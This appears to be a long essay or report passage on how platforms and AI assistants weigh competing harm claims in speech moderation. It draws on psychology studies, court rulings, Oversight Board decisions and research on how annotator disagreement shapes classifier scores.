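The studies measured beliefs about who gets hurt, not actual harm, so they can't show which side's beliefs are accurate. They do help explain why each side doubts the other's sincerity. In 2022, the CEO of a marketing company posted a photograph of himself crying after laying off two employees, and many people online denied that he was really suffering. Womick and colleagues point out that tears and even wounds are only cues to what another person feels. Observers interpret those cues using what they already believe about that kind of person, and moderators presumably do too.

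### Wider words for harm

The writer and reader of a complaint may also understand its words differently. The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* lists his six original examples: abuse, addiction, bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma. Concepts can creep horizontally, to new kinds of events, and vertically, to milder ones.

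In the 1970s, psychologists used "bullying" for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone less powerful. The term has since spread horizontally to offices, shunning and the internet, and vertically to acts that happen once, are unintentional, or target someone of equal or higher power. According to *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, the victim's perception has also become decisive. If a moderation rule used that standard, the complaint would be sufficient proof, and a reviewer would have nothing to check.

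Haslam's case studies are good evidence that psychologists widened their definitions. They are weaker evidence about how users of a platform talk, and they can't show that any particular complaint is exaggerated. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, which presents a questionnaire that measures how broadly a person applies concepts of harm, describes two interpretations of the trend. Societies may be noticing damage they used to ignore, a view often associated with the left, or they may be raising a generation of "fragile and aggrieved victims", a view often associated with the right.

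Neither interpretation fits every example. "Abuse" once meant physical and sexual abuse and now includes emotional abuse and neglect. That change is hard to regret, since a neglected child can suffer as badly as a beaten one. But when "trauma" covers both an assault and an unpleasant comment thread, a moderator can no longer tell from the word how serious the event was. Widening a concept can be a gain or a loss, depending on whether the new cases share what made the old ones serious.

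"Censorship" is not on Haslam's list, but its meaning may have widened in a similar way, from a state banning a book to a platform labeling a post or an assistant declining to write a joke. A moderator can handle both kinds of claim by asking what happened. "This post traumatized me" might mean that someone has stopped sleeping or that they closed the app in disgust, and "you censored me" might mean a lost account or one unanswered request.

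### What hostile speech does to the people it is about

The evidence is strongest for people who are personally attacked. Matthes, Koban and colleagues (2025) examined 206 reviews of research on online hate in *The State of Evidence in Digital Hate Research*. Targets consistently have more depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts than other people, and do worse at school. But this research mostly concerns cyberbullying among teenagers. Of the 39 reviews that pooled results statistically, 90% covered adolescents and only 18% covered adults. Experiments and studies that follow people over time are scarce. Perpetrators have worse mental health too, so some of the association may come from problems that existed before the abuse. Still, repeated attacks by name probably do some damage, and a moderator doesn't need a precise estimate of it to act.

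Hateful speech about a group is different because most people who see it are not its individual targets. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) combines 55 studies of such exposure published up to the end of 2021. It excludes studies of direct victims and separates experiments from correlational studies, which can show an association but not a cause. The table gives the main results in standard deviations, so 0.5 means exposure is associated with a shift of half a standard deviation.

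| Outcome | Experiments | Correlational studies |
|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms | 1.11 (2 studies, 187 people) | 0.27 (5 studies, 1,933 people) |
| Aversion to the content | No clear effect (2 studies, 239 people) | No clear link (3 studies, 2,589 people) |
| Satisfaction with life | Not pooled | −0.19 (3 studies, 1,809 people) |
| Trust between targeted groups and the majority | −0.31 (2 studies, 248 people) | Not pooled |
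| Negative attitudes toward the targeted group | 0.41 (8 studies, 1,803 people) | 0.32 (2 studies, 4,968 people) |

The 1.11 figure for depression is very large, but it comes from only 187 people and will probably shrink if researchers repeat the experiments with more people. The size of the correlational estimate is more believable, though it can't show cause. Averages can also hide much stronger reactions in some people. BFHU's *When Hate Speech Becomes Trauma* (2025) describes a study in which exposure to hate speech in wartime was associated with PTSD, considerably more strongly among people who had trouble managing their emotions.

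The last row of the table matters because, if hateful posts make other readers more hostile to a group, they can damage its members without upsetting them, or even without their knowledge. Exposure had no clear effect on how much people recoiled from the content. A platform that waits for complaints could therefore miss harm that nobody feels, and it could also act on distress that involves no harm. But the effect on attitudes varied so much between experiments that a new one could plausibly find the opposite, and two studies found no link between local online hate and local hate crime.

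Madriaza and colleagues counted only speech that attacks or demeans people for traits such as race or religion. The post in Case 1 is closer to a general statement of opinion. The most relevant research on such statements comes from Taiwan's debate over same-sex marriage. In *How it affects me*, Lee (2025) had 92 young people in one experiment and 411 in another read arguments for same-sex marriage, arguments against it, or control material. Supportive arguments raised positive emotions in both experiments and reduced negative ones in the larger experiment. The effects were similar regardless of the readers' sexual orientation. General arguments can therefore change how people feel, at least for a while, but the improvement from supportive arguments doesn't prove that opposing arguments do lasting damage.

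In *Impacts of Public Debates on Legalizing the Same-Sex Relationships*, 57.4% of participants said the debate had hurt their mood or sleep, and those who were not heterosexual were more likely to report effects in every area of life. *Effect of Same-Sex Marriage Referendums on the Suicidal Ideation Rate* compared a survey taken 23 months before Taiwan's 2018 referendums with one taken a week after them. Suicidal thoughts had become more common among people who were not heterosexual, but not among heterosexuals. By the second survey, though, voters had rejected same-sex marriage by about two to one, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the campaign's arguments and how much from losing the vote.

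The trans users in Case 1 can fairly cite these surveys as evidence that a hostile public debate may do serious damage, but not as evidence that removing one side's statements would prevent that damage, since the debate and the vote would have continued elsewhere.

### What removal and refusal do

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* that hiding hostile posts made readers feel worse. They recruited 664 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer and asked them to install a browser extension. For a randomly chosen part of the group, the extension hid every post and comment that scored above 0.33 on a widely used toxicity classifier, which estimates the share of annotators who would call a text toxic.

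After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations worse among people with filtered feeds than among the others. The share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same amount of harmless content had no such effect. Loneliness rose more than any other outcome measured, by 0.34 standard deviations. The damage was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers. The researchers think the filter removed rude posts that also kept users in touch with friends and with their own political side.

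The experiment tested rudeness in general, not contempt for the reader's own group, so a trans user might still feel much better if their feed no longer contained posts demeaning trans people. The researchers also stress that reducing hateful content can prevent violence against minorities. The experiment mainly weakens the case for hiding rude posts for readers' sake. The researchers suggest labeling such posts and letting each user decide whether to look.

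Less of this evidence concerns people whose posts a platform removes. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) summarizes studies of real interventions, which found that restrictions and bans on Reddit can reduce harmful behavior but can also reduce participation or push the behavior elsewhere. Many users who lose their accounts leave or become less toxic, and the same measure can affect users very differently. Trans users in Case 1 describe leaving a platform as a setback, so it should also count as one for people who leave after being moderated, at least when they had broken no reasonable rule.

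These studies mostly track what users do next, whereas the research on hate speech also measures depression, trust and satisfaction with life, so the two sides are hard to compare. If a woman stops posting about sports after a platform deletes her argument, the data show that she posts less, but not whether she feels humiliated, has lost interest or is now afraid to speak. None of the studies described here measured how people are affected when an AI assistant declines a request. They therefore neither support nor undermine the former believers' claim in Case 2, and a company shouldn't treat the missing measurement as proof that refusals are harmless.

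### Organized complaints

Mass reporting is an organized effort to get a post or account removed by filing many complaints about it. In December 2021, Meta said it had taken down a network in Vietnam that had submitted hundreds and sometimes thousands of false complaints against activists and other critics of the government. Members of such a network can file a complaint by selecting a category on a form, whether or not anything has offended them.

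The "heckler's veto" is a broader problem, and it can arise even when every complaint is sincere. Lawyers use the term when officials silence a speaker because the audience might react badly, which lets the angriest listeners decide what may be said. In 1992, the US Supreme Court struck down a Georgia county's rule that let officials charge more for a demonstration permit if they expected to need more police.

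Suppose a platform automatically hides any post that 500 people report within an hour. A church or advocacy group with 20,000 followers can reach that number by sending out one link, but former members of a small sect can't, however badly a post affects them. The threshold rewards organization, and groups that learn this have a reason to organize more. This worsens the problem Simpson described, that regulating offense can produce more of it.

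An organized complaint can still be justified. People who face the same abuse every day get tired of reporting it and may reasonably ask others to help. The platform should read the post no matter who complained, but it shouldn't count complaints as votes. Ten complaints from unconnected people may show more about a post's effects than a thousand sent within minutes of an organizer's call for complaints, because the thousand may reflect one person's opinion.

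Users can't mass-report a sketch that an assistant wrote in a private chat, but groups of believers or former believers could organize their members to give bad ratings to a certain kind of answer. Those ratings might affect later training if the developer uses them.

### What else a system needs to know

A sincere report is strong evidence that the person is distressed but much weaker evidence of harm, because people also complain about speech that only offends them. Suppose that 10 posts in every 100 drive someone off a platform and the other 90 at most upset people. If users report 9 of the 10 damaging posts and 45 of the others, a report raises the chance that a post is damaging only from 10% to about 17% (9 out of 54).

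Suppose that 6 of the 9 damaging posts that users reported belonged to a series of messages to one person, as did only 3 of the other 45 reported posts. Of the 9 reported posts in such a series, 6 are damaging, or 67%. These numbers are invented, but a few facts about what happened can be better evidence of damage than a stronger statement of how it felt.

| Fact | Why it matters | What a model can see in one conversation |
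|---|---|---|
| Targeting | The evidence of damage is strongest for people who are attacked personally | Often a name, a photograph or a stated recipient, though a user can leave these out |
| Repetition | Many messages can add up to harm when a single one would not | Repeated requests in the same chat, but not what other users post or, without memory, what this user asked before |
| Effect on conduct | Leaving, hiding or falling silent sets back a person's interests, whichever side they are on | Only what the user says about it |
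| Independence of complaints | Coordinated reports may reflect one opinion | Nothing, since the model hears from one person |

A moderation system that receives a post without its history has even less to go on than an assistant, but the platform that runs it has better information. In Case 1, the platform could limit the reach of such posts for a random half of its users and check whether trans users in that half stay longer and speak more openly. It would also have to measure whether the women and believers who wrote the posts stop posting about the subject or leave.

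An assistant can't run that experiment during a chat. In Case 2, it can ask who the sketch is for, but it can't observe how believers would react or how a refusal would affect the user. So the developer has to study those effects across many conversations before deciding what the assistant should do in a single chat.

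## How courts and platform boards decide when both sides plead harm

Courts and platform boards rarely know exactly how a piece of speech affects people either, but they can hear from both sides and usually publish their reasons. Outsiders can then see which facts changed the result and ask whether software could check the same facts.

### Religious insult in European law

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 10 protects expression but allows restrictions that are necessary in a democratic society, for example to protect morals or the rights of others. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the Court held that Article 10 also protects ideas that "offend, shock or disturb" the state or any part of the population.

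Richard Handyside, the publisher who brought that case, lost despite the rule it is famous for. He had published *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a manual for schoolchildren with a section on sex, and an English court had fined him and ordered the copies destroyed. The Strasbourg judges thought national authorities were better placed to say what morals required in their own country, and gave them a "margin of appreciation", meaning room for discretion.

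In *Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria* (1994), an association planned six showings in Innsbruck of a satirical film that portrays God as senile and Jesus as a simpleton. The association had announced the film's subject, charged admission and excluded anyone under 17. The Catholic diocese complained, and the authorities seized the film before the first public showing. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the seizure by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that believers have a right to respect for their religious feelings, that speakers should avoid "gratuitously offensive" expression, and that most people in the region were Catholic. The dissenters answered that people likely to take offense had enough warning to stay away.

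The Court again sided with Austria, this time unanimously, in *E.S. v. Austria* (2018). A woman giving seminars on Islam at an institute of the right-wing Freedom Party had suggested that Muhammad had pedophile tendencies because, according to tradition, his wife Aisha was a child when they married. An undercover journalist reported her, and Austrian courts fined her 480 euros. The Strasbourg judges considered the remark a value judgment without enough factual basis, and an abusive attack that could stir up prejudice and endanger religious peace.

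These rulings are formally consistent with *Handyside*, which the state also won, but they are hard to reconcile with it in substance. *Handyside* protects ideas that shock any part of the population, including believers, and that protection does little if shocking believers can itself violate their rights. The Innsbruck ruling allowed more restriction than Feinberg's test would, because hardly anyone who objected to the film would have seen it. It also protected the feelings of a large local majority, the group least likely to need such protection.

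A later case, *Rabczewska v. Poland* (2022), narrows the gap. A Polish court had fined a pop singer for saying in an interview that the Bible's writers had been drinking wine and smoking herbs. The Strasbourg Court found that the fine violated her freedom of expression because the Polish courts had not shown that her remarks were likely to stir up hatred or disturb the peace. By that reasoning, a state would need evidence of more than hurt feelings to ban the sketch in Case 2. But all these rulings concern what a state may forbid, and they allow different answers in different countries, so a company can't get a single worldwide rule for its assistant from them.

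### The American contrast

In 2006, members of the Westboro Baptist Church picketed near the funeral of Matthew Snyder, a US Marine killed in Iraq, with signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers". They believed God was punishing America for tolerating homosexuality. Snyder's father sued them for emotional distress, and a jury awarded him $10.9 million, which the trial judge cut to $5 million.

In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the US Supreme Court ruled for the church by eight votes to one. The majority did not doubt the father's pain, but it ruled as it did because the signs mostly addressed public issues and the picketers had stood peacefully on public land, about 1,000 feet from the funeral, where the police had told them to stand. It also thought a jury deciding whether speech was "outrageous" would probably punish views it disliked. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, saw a vicious verbal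 attack on a private family at its most vulnerable moment and thought the church could have made its point in countless other places.

The state could stop a film in Innsbruck that believers could easily avoid, while a grieving father in the United States could not collect damages for a protest aimed partly at his son. American law still lets governments limit where and when people protest, and it punishes true threats and incitement to imminent violence. None of these rulings or rules binds companies such as Meta or OpenAI.

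### Ontario's procedure for competing rights

European and American judges mostly ask whether a restriction on speech went too far. Human rights officials in the Canadian province of Ontario start with two claims and ask whether an organization can satisfy both. The Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Analysis for addressing competing human rights situations* sets out five steps, mainly for employers, landlords and service providers:

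1. Find out what each claim is about, from the people who make it.
2. Check that the claims connect to legal rights and fall within their scope. One woman objected to an anti-abortion inscription on a monument on Catholic Church property, and a tribunal dismissed her claim because it had no jurisdiction over religious teaching there.
3. Ask whether either right suffers more than minimal interference. Canadian courts have generally found that other people's same-sex marriages do not substantially interfere with a religious objector's rights, unless religious organizations must perform the weddings.
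4. Look for a solution that lets both sides enjoy their rights. If a teacher needs a service dog and a student is allergic to it, the student might attend another session.
5. If there is no such solution, look for the "next best" one, which impairs rights as little as possible.

The organization then decides, and should explain its decision to both sides.

The Commission says there is "no hierarchy of rights", so neither religion nor equality automatically outranks the other. A decision-maker can still rank the two claims in a particular case, because the core of a right gets more protection than its edge. Believers' claim to worship is at the core of religious freedom, while a claim that strangers should not joke about their religion's founder is probably at the edge. The Commission also asks decision-makers to consider the interests of marginalized groups when limiting a right, so a group's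 vulnerability affects the compromise but does not decide in advance which side wins.

Case 2 probably ends at the third step, because a private sketch does not stop any believer from practicing the faith, and refusing to make one does little to stop a former believer from criticizing that faith. If neither side faces a real burden, there is no conflict of rights, and the company has to decide on other grounds. Case 1 is more likely to get past the third step, because people on both sides say the outcome affects whether they can take part in public discussion. The fourth step would then favor tools that let trans users filter out such posts while other users continue the argument, though filters don't change what everyone else reads.

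Canada's Supreme Court took a similar approach in a 2012 case about a witness who wanted to testify in a niqab, a veil that covers the face. It said courts should accommodate both claims where possible and otherwise balance them case by case. According to Mondaq's *How to balance competing rights*, neither the courts nor Ontario's human rights tribunal has explicitly endorsed the Commission's framework. The Commission also acknowledges that different principles can lead to different results at the framework's fifth step, a gap much like the one Feinberg left for legislators.

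### A belief, and the way someone expresses it

An English case resembles Case 1. Kristie Higgs, a Christian who worked at a school, shared Facebook posts objecting to lessons that taught "gender fluidity" and presented same-sex marriage as equivalent to marriage between a man and a woman. A parent complained, and the school dismissed her. In *Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025), the Court of Appeal found that the dismissal was unlawful discrimination. The UK Supreme Court later refused to hear the school's appeal (Moss, 2025, *School's bid to appeal Kristie Higgs ruling refused by Supreme Court*).

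Both sides agreed by then that equality law protected Higgs's beliefs. The judges held that an employer may not dismiss someone merely for expressing a protected belief, even if it fears others will take offense and blame it. It may act if the person expressed the belief in an objectionable way, but its response must be proportionate. The school cited its reputation and insulting references to "the LGBT crowd."

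Three facts decided the case. Higgs had worked at the school for six years without complaint, and nothing suggested that she would treat gay or trans pupils differently. Her posts were provocative but did not express hatred or disgust for gay or trans people. Few people could see her account, so the risk to the school's reputation was slight. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Employee's dismissal for social media posts was unlawful discrimination* (2025), the judges accepted that the language was offensive but still thought dismissal went too far.

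Separating a belief from its expression has the same weakness as Feinberg's similar distinction for opinions, because critics of a belief may object to any way of expressing it. Higgs had also copied most of the text from other people's posts, and said she endorsed the message but not the wording. This is awkward for software, since a classifier that scored the posts would have been scoring language that she had not written and partly disowned.

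The ruling binds employers, so it doesn't require a platform to keep the post in Case 1. Losing a post is also much less serious than losing a job, so a platform could more easily show that removal was proportionate. But a platform that followed the court's reasoning would need to find something wrong with the post apart from the belief it expresses and the complaints about it, and the bare statement that trans women are men contains little else to object to.

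### Meta's current rules

Meta's hateful conduct policy, as it stood in late November 2026, lists prohibited attacks in two tiers. The more serious tier covers slurs, comparisons of people to animals or disease, and claims that members of a protected group are violent criminals or sexual predators. The second covers insults, certain expressions of disgust, and calls to exclude a group.

Meta's exceptions let users call for sex-based exclusion from bathrooms and sports. Users may also allege "mental illness or abnormality" on the basis of gender or sexual orientation, which Meta justifies by pointing to political and religious debate. A user may therefore post that gay people are mentally ill but not that Catholics are. Swapping the groups changes the result, and debate is a weak reason for the difference, since people also argue about religion. Meta could allow debate about sexual morality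 without allowing claims that gay people are mentally ill.

In 2025, the Oversight Board objected to the word "transgenderism" in Meta's policy and asked the company to examine how its new rules could hurt LGBTQ people. Meta declined to commit to substantive changes, according to Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'*. The word was still in the policy in November 2026.

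The post in Case 1 would almost certainly stay up under these rules, because it contains none of the listed attacks.

### The gender identity videos

In 2025, the Oversight Board considered two captioned videos. The caption on the bathroom video, viewed about 43,000 times, called the trans woman a "male student who thinks he's a girl". The caption on the race video, viewed about 140,000 times, named the teenage winner and called her a "boy who thinks he's a girl".

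The users who appealed called the first post transphobic and the second an attack on a child. People on the other side said removal would take away words they needed. One woman wrote in the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* that continuing to call "biological men what they are" was very important to her. The campaign group Independent Women (2025) welcomed the result as a victory for advocates of women-only sports and spaces.

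To decide whether the posts amounted to incitement, the Board used six factors from the Rabat Plan of Action, a United Nations document on incitement to hatred. The majority and minority disagreed on almost all of them.

| Factor | Majority: leave up | Minority: remove |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Trans people face violence, but coarse posts about policy do not by themselves incite it | Violence is getting worse, so Meta must take more care |
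| Speaker | Influential and provocative, but with no authority to instruct anyone | A large following and a record of hostility to LGBTQ people |
| Intent | No sign of advocating harm; human rights law permits sex-based access rules | Deliberate misgendering, to attack two people and trans people generally |
| Content and form | No call for violence or discrimination, even an implied one | The bathroom post relies on the stereotype of trans women as sexual predators |
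| Reach | Does not change the result | More than 180,000 views and reactions, and hundreds of hateful comments |
| Likelihood of harm | Neither likely nor imminent | The account has links to earlier threats; waiting until violence is imminent would be too late |

The main disagreement is in the last row. The majority wanted a direct connection between these posts and a particular danger, while the minority thought it was enough that such rhetoric makes violence more likely over time. The minority may well be right about that effect, but its argument applies to thousands of posts and would support removing nearly all of them. The majority's test has the opposite fault, because if harm builds up across many posts, a board that examines them one at a time will never find one that causes it.

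The majority also argued that removal would drive people with prejudiced views to other platforms, where they would mostly meet people who agree with them. It did not weigh this against the chance that trans people would leave instead.

The athlete's case also raised a question about bullying. Meta's rules protect most minors from claims about their gender identity, but not a minor who is a "voluntary public figure". The majority thought she had become one by choosing to compete in a state championship that was bound to attract attention. The minority replied that most of the attention came from her gender identity, which she had not chosen, and that the rule forced her to either give up her sport or put up with harassment. Meta said it would have kept both posts as newsworthy even if they had broken its rules, so she might not have benefited even if the minority's view had prevailed.

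### "From the River to the Sea"

The second decision, the Oversight Board's *Posts That Include “From the River to the Sea”* (2024), concerned three Facebook items containing a slogan about the land between the Jordan River and the Mediterranean, which covers Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories. The items were from November 2023, weeks after Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel and Israel began its military campaign in Gaza. One was a comment with hashtags such as "#DefundIsrael". Another was an image of watermelon slices spelling out the slogan, seen about 8 million times. The third was a Canadian organization's statement of solidarity with Palestinians.

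The users who appealed called the slogan antisemitic and a call for genocide. Many Jewish people hear it as defending the October 7 attacks or demanding the end of Israel, and Hamas used the phrase in its 2017 charter. Many Palestinians and their supporters use it to call for equal rights or a ceasefire. They said removing it would silence people trying to show the world what was happening in Gaza, and some thought treating it as genocidal reflected prejudice against Muslims. Each side could also cite a rise in hate crimes. London police recorded 547 antisemitic hate crimes in October 2023, up from 39 a year earlier, and 214 Islamophobic ones, up from 75.

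The Board applied the same six factors and agreed unanimously that the three items should stay. None mentioned Hamas or called for violence, and all showed signs of solidarity with Palestinians. The Board gave little weight to the 8 million views because it saw no clear risk of harm. It also repeated that protecting people from offense alone is not a legitimate reason to restrict speech.

Members disagreed about how Meta should treat future posts. A minority wanted Meta to presume that the slogan glorifies Hamas unless the post clearly signals otherwise, because the attacks had changed what the words conveyed. The majority objected that the slogan was older than Hamas and had several meanings. It opposed banning the phrase, presuming that it glorifies Hamas, or even using it to trigger review.

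That last step seems too strict, since a human check need not burden the speaker. The majority worried that automated tools read context badly, and Meta had made its tools more aggressive during the conflict. The minority's proposal is also less clear than it sounds. The watermelon image had no caption, and its only text besides the slogan was "Palestine will be free", yet the minority found clear signals that it did not endorse Hamas. If so little is enough, the presumption might affect few posts.

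Whether the presumption is sensible depends on how many ambiguous uses of the slogan are meant to endorse Hamas. Suppose there are 40,000 ambiguous posts. If 2% are meant as endorsements, the presumption removes 39,200 other posts to catch 800. If 60% are, it removes 16,000 to catch 24,000. The Board didn't know the actual percentage. Its researchers found no surviving posts that used the phrase while explicitly calling for the death of Jewish people, but Meta might already have deleted such posts and gave the Board no data on them.

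### Decisions from 2026

More recent rulings have ordered removals when a post attacks a whole group. In February 2026, the Oversight Board (2026) overturned Meta's decisions to leave up two posts that used monkey emojis to compare Black people to monkeys.

The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) was a harder case. A fabricated video showed a Scottish councillor saying that refugees were welcome "even if they rape our women". The majority read this as an accusation against refugees as a group, while Meta had thought it referred only to some refugees, and ordered Meta to remove the video. A minority thought the video targeted the politician's supposed views and, as political speech, should face a higher threshold for removal.

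The Oversight Board announced another case of this kind, about a post on African immigrants filling Ukraine's labor shortage, in *Board to Probe Policies on Migration Commentary in Ukraine Case* (2026).

### Which steps software could follow

A good way to test whether a fact mattered is to change it and ask whether the result would still stand. The changes in the table are invented, but each would at least have given the losing side a much better argument.

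| Fact | A change that might reverse the result | What software could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The fake councillor accuses two particular men instead of refugees | Names and groups, usually; not who an unclear "they" refers to |
| Intent | The watermelon image adds "by any means necessary" | Known phrases and symbols; not what someone meant by an ambiguous post |
| Context | Higgs had treated gay pupils worse than others | Only what someone has recorded and supplied |
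| Likelihood of violence | The bathroom caption urges readers to confront the woman | An explicit call; a forecast without one would be little better than a guess |
| Less restrictive options | The school gives Higgs a warning instead of dismissing her | A list of options; not whether a milder one is enough |

A language model could follow much of Ontario's procedure. It could state each claim fairly, ask what each side stands to lose, and suggest milder measures that a hurried reviewer would overlook. The first step would be harder because it depends on hearing from the people affected, and the believers in Case 2 are not in the chat.

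Hearing people also has value in itself. The Commission quotes an Ontario court's view that people who can put their case fully and get a reasoned explanation receive some recognition of their right even if they lose. The users who reported the slogan got much less. For the watermelon image alone, 937 people filed 951 reports, some of which reached human reviewers. But automated tools closed every appeal to Meta over the three items without human review. Software could send these users a fuller explanation, but that explanation would have little value if the stated reasons had played no part in the decision.

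The Board took almost eight months to decide the two gender identity cases after announcing them. At that speed, its method suits writing rules better than judging millions of posts. The minority's presumption about the slogan is the easiest rule to automate in any of these disputes, since software can find a phrase and check for listed exceptions. The majority instead asked Meta to read each post as a whole, which protects more speech only if the reader, human or machine, understands context well.

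## How moderation systems turn disagreement into a score

The Oversight Board's members spent months on two videos and published their disagreement along with the result. A moderation system has to judge millions of posts, and it outputs only a number for each. When that number comes from a model trained on labeled posts, it depends on how the company handled disagreement among its annotators. Usually the company combines several annotators' labels for a post into one, and the model learns to predict the combined label. Combining the labels can settle a dispute like Case 1 before anyone trains a model.

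### Ten annotators and one post

Suppose ten annotators label the statement "trans women are men," with "hateful" counted as 1 and "acceptable" as 0. The three who are trans call it hateful, and the other seven call it acceptable. This example is simplified, since real annotators rarely divide this neatly.

Suppose also that the model learns the combined label perfectly, so that a similar post gets the same score. The platform removes posts that score 0.5 or more, sends those between 0.25 and 0.5 to a human reviewer, and leaves the rest alone.

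| How the company combines the labels | Calculation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "Acceptable" wins 7 to 3 | 0 | The post stays up |
| Simple average | 3 ÷ 10 | 0.3 | A human reviews it |
| Equal weight per group | (1 + 0) ÷ 2 | 0.5 | The platform removes it |

The annotators, their labels and the thresholds are the same in every row. A better model would only reproduce the company's choice more faithfully.

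To calculate the gap between the last two rows, let *k* be the share of annotators who belong to the targeted group, *a* the share of those members who call the post hateful, and *b* the share of the other annotators who do. The simple average is *ka* + (1 − *k*)*b*, and equal weight per group gives (*a* + *b*)/2. The second exceeds the first by (*a* − *b*)(½ − *k*), which is 0.2 here. The gap disappears if the two groups agree or if members of the targeted group make up half the annotators. Recruitment therefore also sets how much weight each group gets in a simple average. If a company recruited five trans annotators out of ten and each group voted as it did here, the simple average would also be 0.5.

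A group that supplies three of the ten annotators loses a majority vote whenever everyone else disagrees with it. Weighting the groups equally gives each trans annotator more than twice the influence of each other annotator. If one of the three trans annotators changes her mind, the score drops from 0.5 to 0.33 and the platform no longer removes the post.

The company also has to decide which groups' claims count before it can calculate a score that gives them equal weight. The believers who object to removal have a claim too. Suppose three of the seven other annotators are believers, and the company counts them as a separate group. The average of the three groups is then (1 + 0 + 0)/3, or 0.33, and the post goes to a reviewer.

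Majority vote is the most common method. According to *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, 48 datasets used a simple majority, 27 brought in additional annotators and 9 discarded disputed examples. If the post in Case 1 were discarded, the model would have to classify similar posts using only examples that all the annotators agreed on. More than half of the datasets did not report who the annotators were, so nobody can recalculate their labels with different weights.

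### Who the annotators are

Researchers have known for about a decade that labels depend on who gives them. According to *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), an early study by Waseem found that amateurs labeled more text as hate speech than experts did. Later studies linked labels to annotators' age, education, first language and beliefs. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a survey of this research, cites work on jury learning, a method that lets a platform choose whose predicted judgments count. In that work, changing the makeup of a simulated jury of annotators altered 14% of toxicity verdicts.

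*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) found that outsiders called posts about a group toxic more often than the group's own members did. The study collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, with half of the ratings for each post coming from members of the group concerned. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders tended to see more harm than members did in posts about women, Black people, Jewish people and LGBTQ people, but in posts about Asian people they more often missed harm that members saw.

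Giving the targeted group more weight would therefore sometimes keep posts up. If the three members in the worked example accepted a post that the seven outsiders called hateful, giving the two groups equal weight would lower its score from 0.7 to 0.5.

Suvarna and colleagues treat group members' ratings as the correct answer. Existing moderation tools matched those ratings 63.6% of the time on average. This is a reasonable way to check whether a tool protects people the way they want. But when another group also claims harm, it measures agreement with only one side. The posts also came from a collection of machine-written text, so they may not resemble what people usually argue about online.

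Members of a group disagree among themselves too. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* concerns reclaimed language, slurs that members of the targeted group use about themselves in a friendly or defiant way. It argues that comparing insiders with outsiders hides this disagreement, much as a majority vote hides the minority's view. Such a comparison would average the views of a gay man who likes the word "queer" and one who remembers it from beatings.

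Another proposal is to record every group's objections. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) models the rules that annotators seem to follow when they call something unsafe. Most demographic groups had rules that flagged some items the majority considered safe, and the paper suggests adding those rules to the majority's. But these rules can only make an item look less safe. A believer who thinks removing a post would wrong her has no way to say so, so in a dispute between two groups this method always favors removal.

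### Where annotators disagree most

The distinction between harm and offense has a rough counterpart in labeling. In HateXplain, a widely used collection of 20,148 posts, three annotators labeled each post hateful, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* that annotators disagreed about 48.7% of the posts used for training. In 42.6% of the 950 disputed posts set aside for testing, annotators disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or merely offensive.

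HateXplain's annotators also marked the words that led them to their label. In 58% of the pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, at least half of the words marked by either annotator were marked by both. They were apparently applying different thresholds to the same evidence, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason they disagreed. But with only three annotators per post and no information about their backgrounds, Muhumuza and colleagues could not tell whether group membership contributed to the disagreement.

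They then trained one version of a small language model on majority labels, one on the proportions of votes, and one on each annotator's labels separately, averaging the predictions. All three matched the majority label on about 80% or more of the undisputed posts but on only 55% to 58% of the disputed ones. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since a disputed post has no agreed answer to match. The difference in confidence is more worrying. When the majority-trained model was wrong about a post that annotators had split over as hateful or offensive, its average confidence was 0.71, compared with 0.50 for the model trained on individual annotators' labels. A moderator who saw the first model's score would have little reason to suspect that people disagreed about the post.

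### Seven systems and identical attacks

Training data, policies and thresholds also vary between companies. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) measured how much systems disagree about the same text as a result. They built each attack from the word "all" or "some", the name of one of 125 groups, a stock hostile phrase and, usually, a call for exclusion or violence. This produced 958,500 attacks, the same 7,668 for every group. Friendly and neutral sentences brought the total to over 1.3 million.

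Seven systems scored each sentence from 0 to 1. Two were services built for moderation, one from OpenAI and one from the French company Mistral. Four were general-purpose language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The seventh was Perspective API, Google's tool for scoring the toxicity of comments.

Mistral's moderation service was the strictest, averaging 0.943 across all the attacks, and Perspective API was the most lenient, averaging 0.514. Scores also depended on the kind of group attacked.

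| Category of group | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 0.822 | 0.194 |
| Race | 0.786 | 0.231 |
| Gender | 0.769 | 0.223 |
| Religion | 0.737 | 0.246 |
| Disability | 0.719 | 0.252 |
| Occupation | 0.696 | 0.251 |
| Migration | 0.686 | 0.270 |
| Age | 0.599 | 0.288 |
| Class | 0.576 | 0.296 |
| Ideology | 0.557 | 0.280 |
| Education | 0.557 | 0.311 |
| Interest group | 0.500 | 0.311 |

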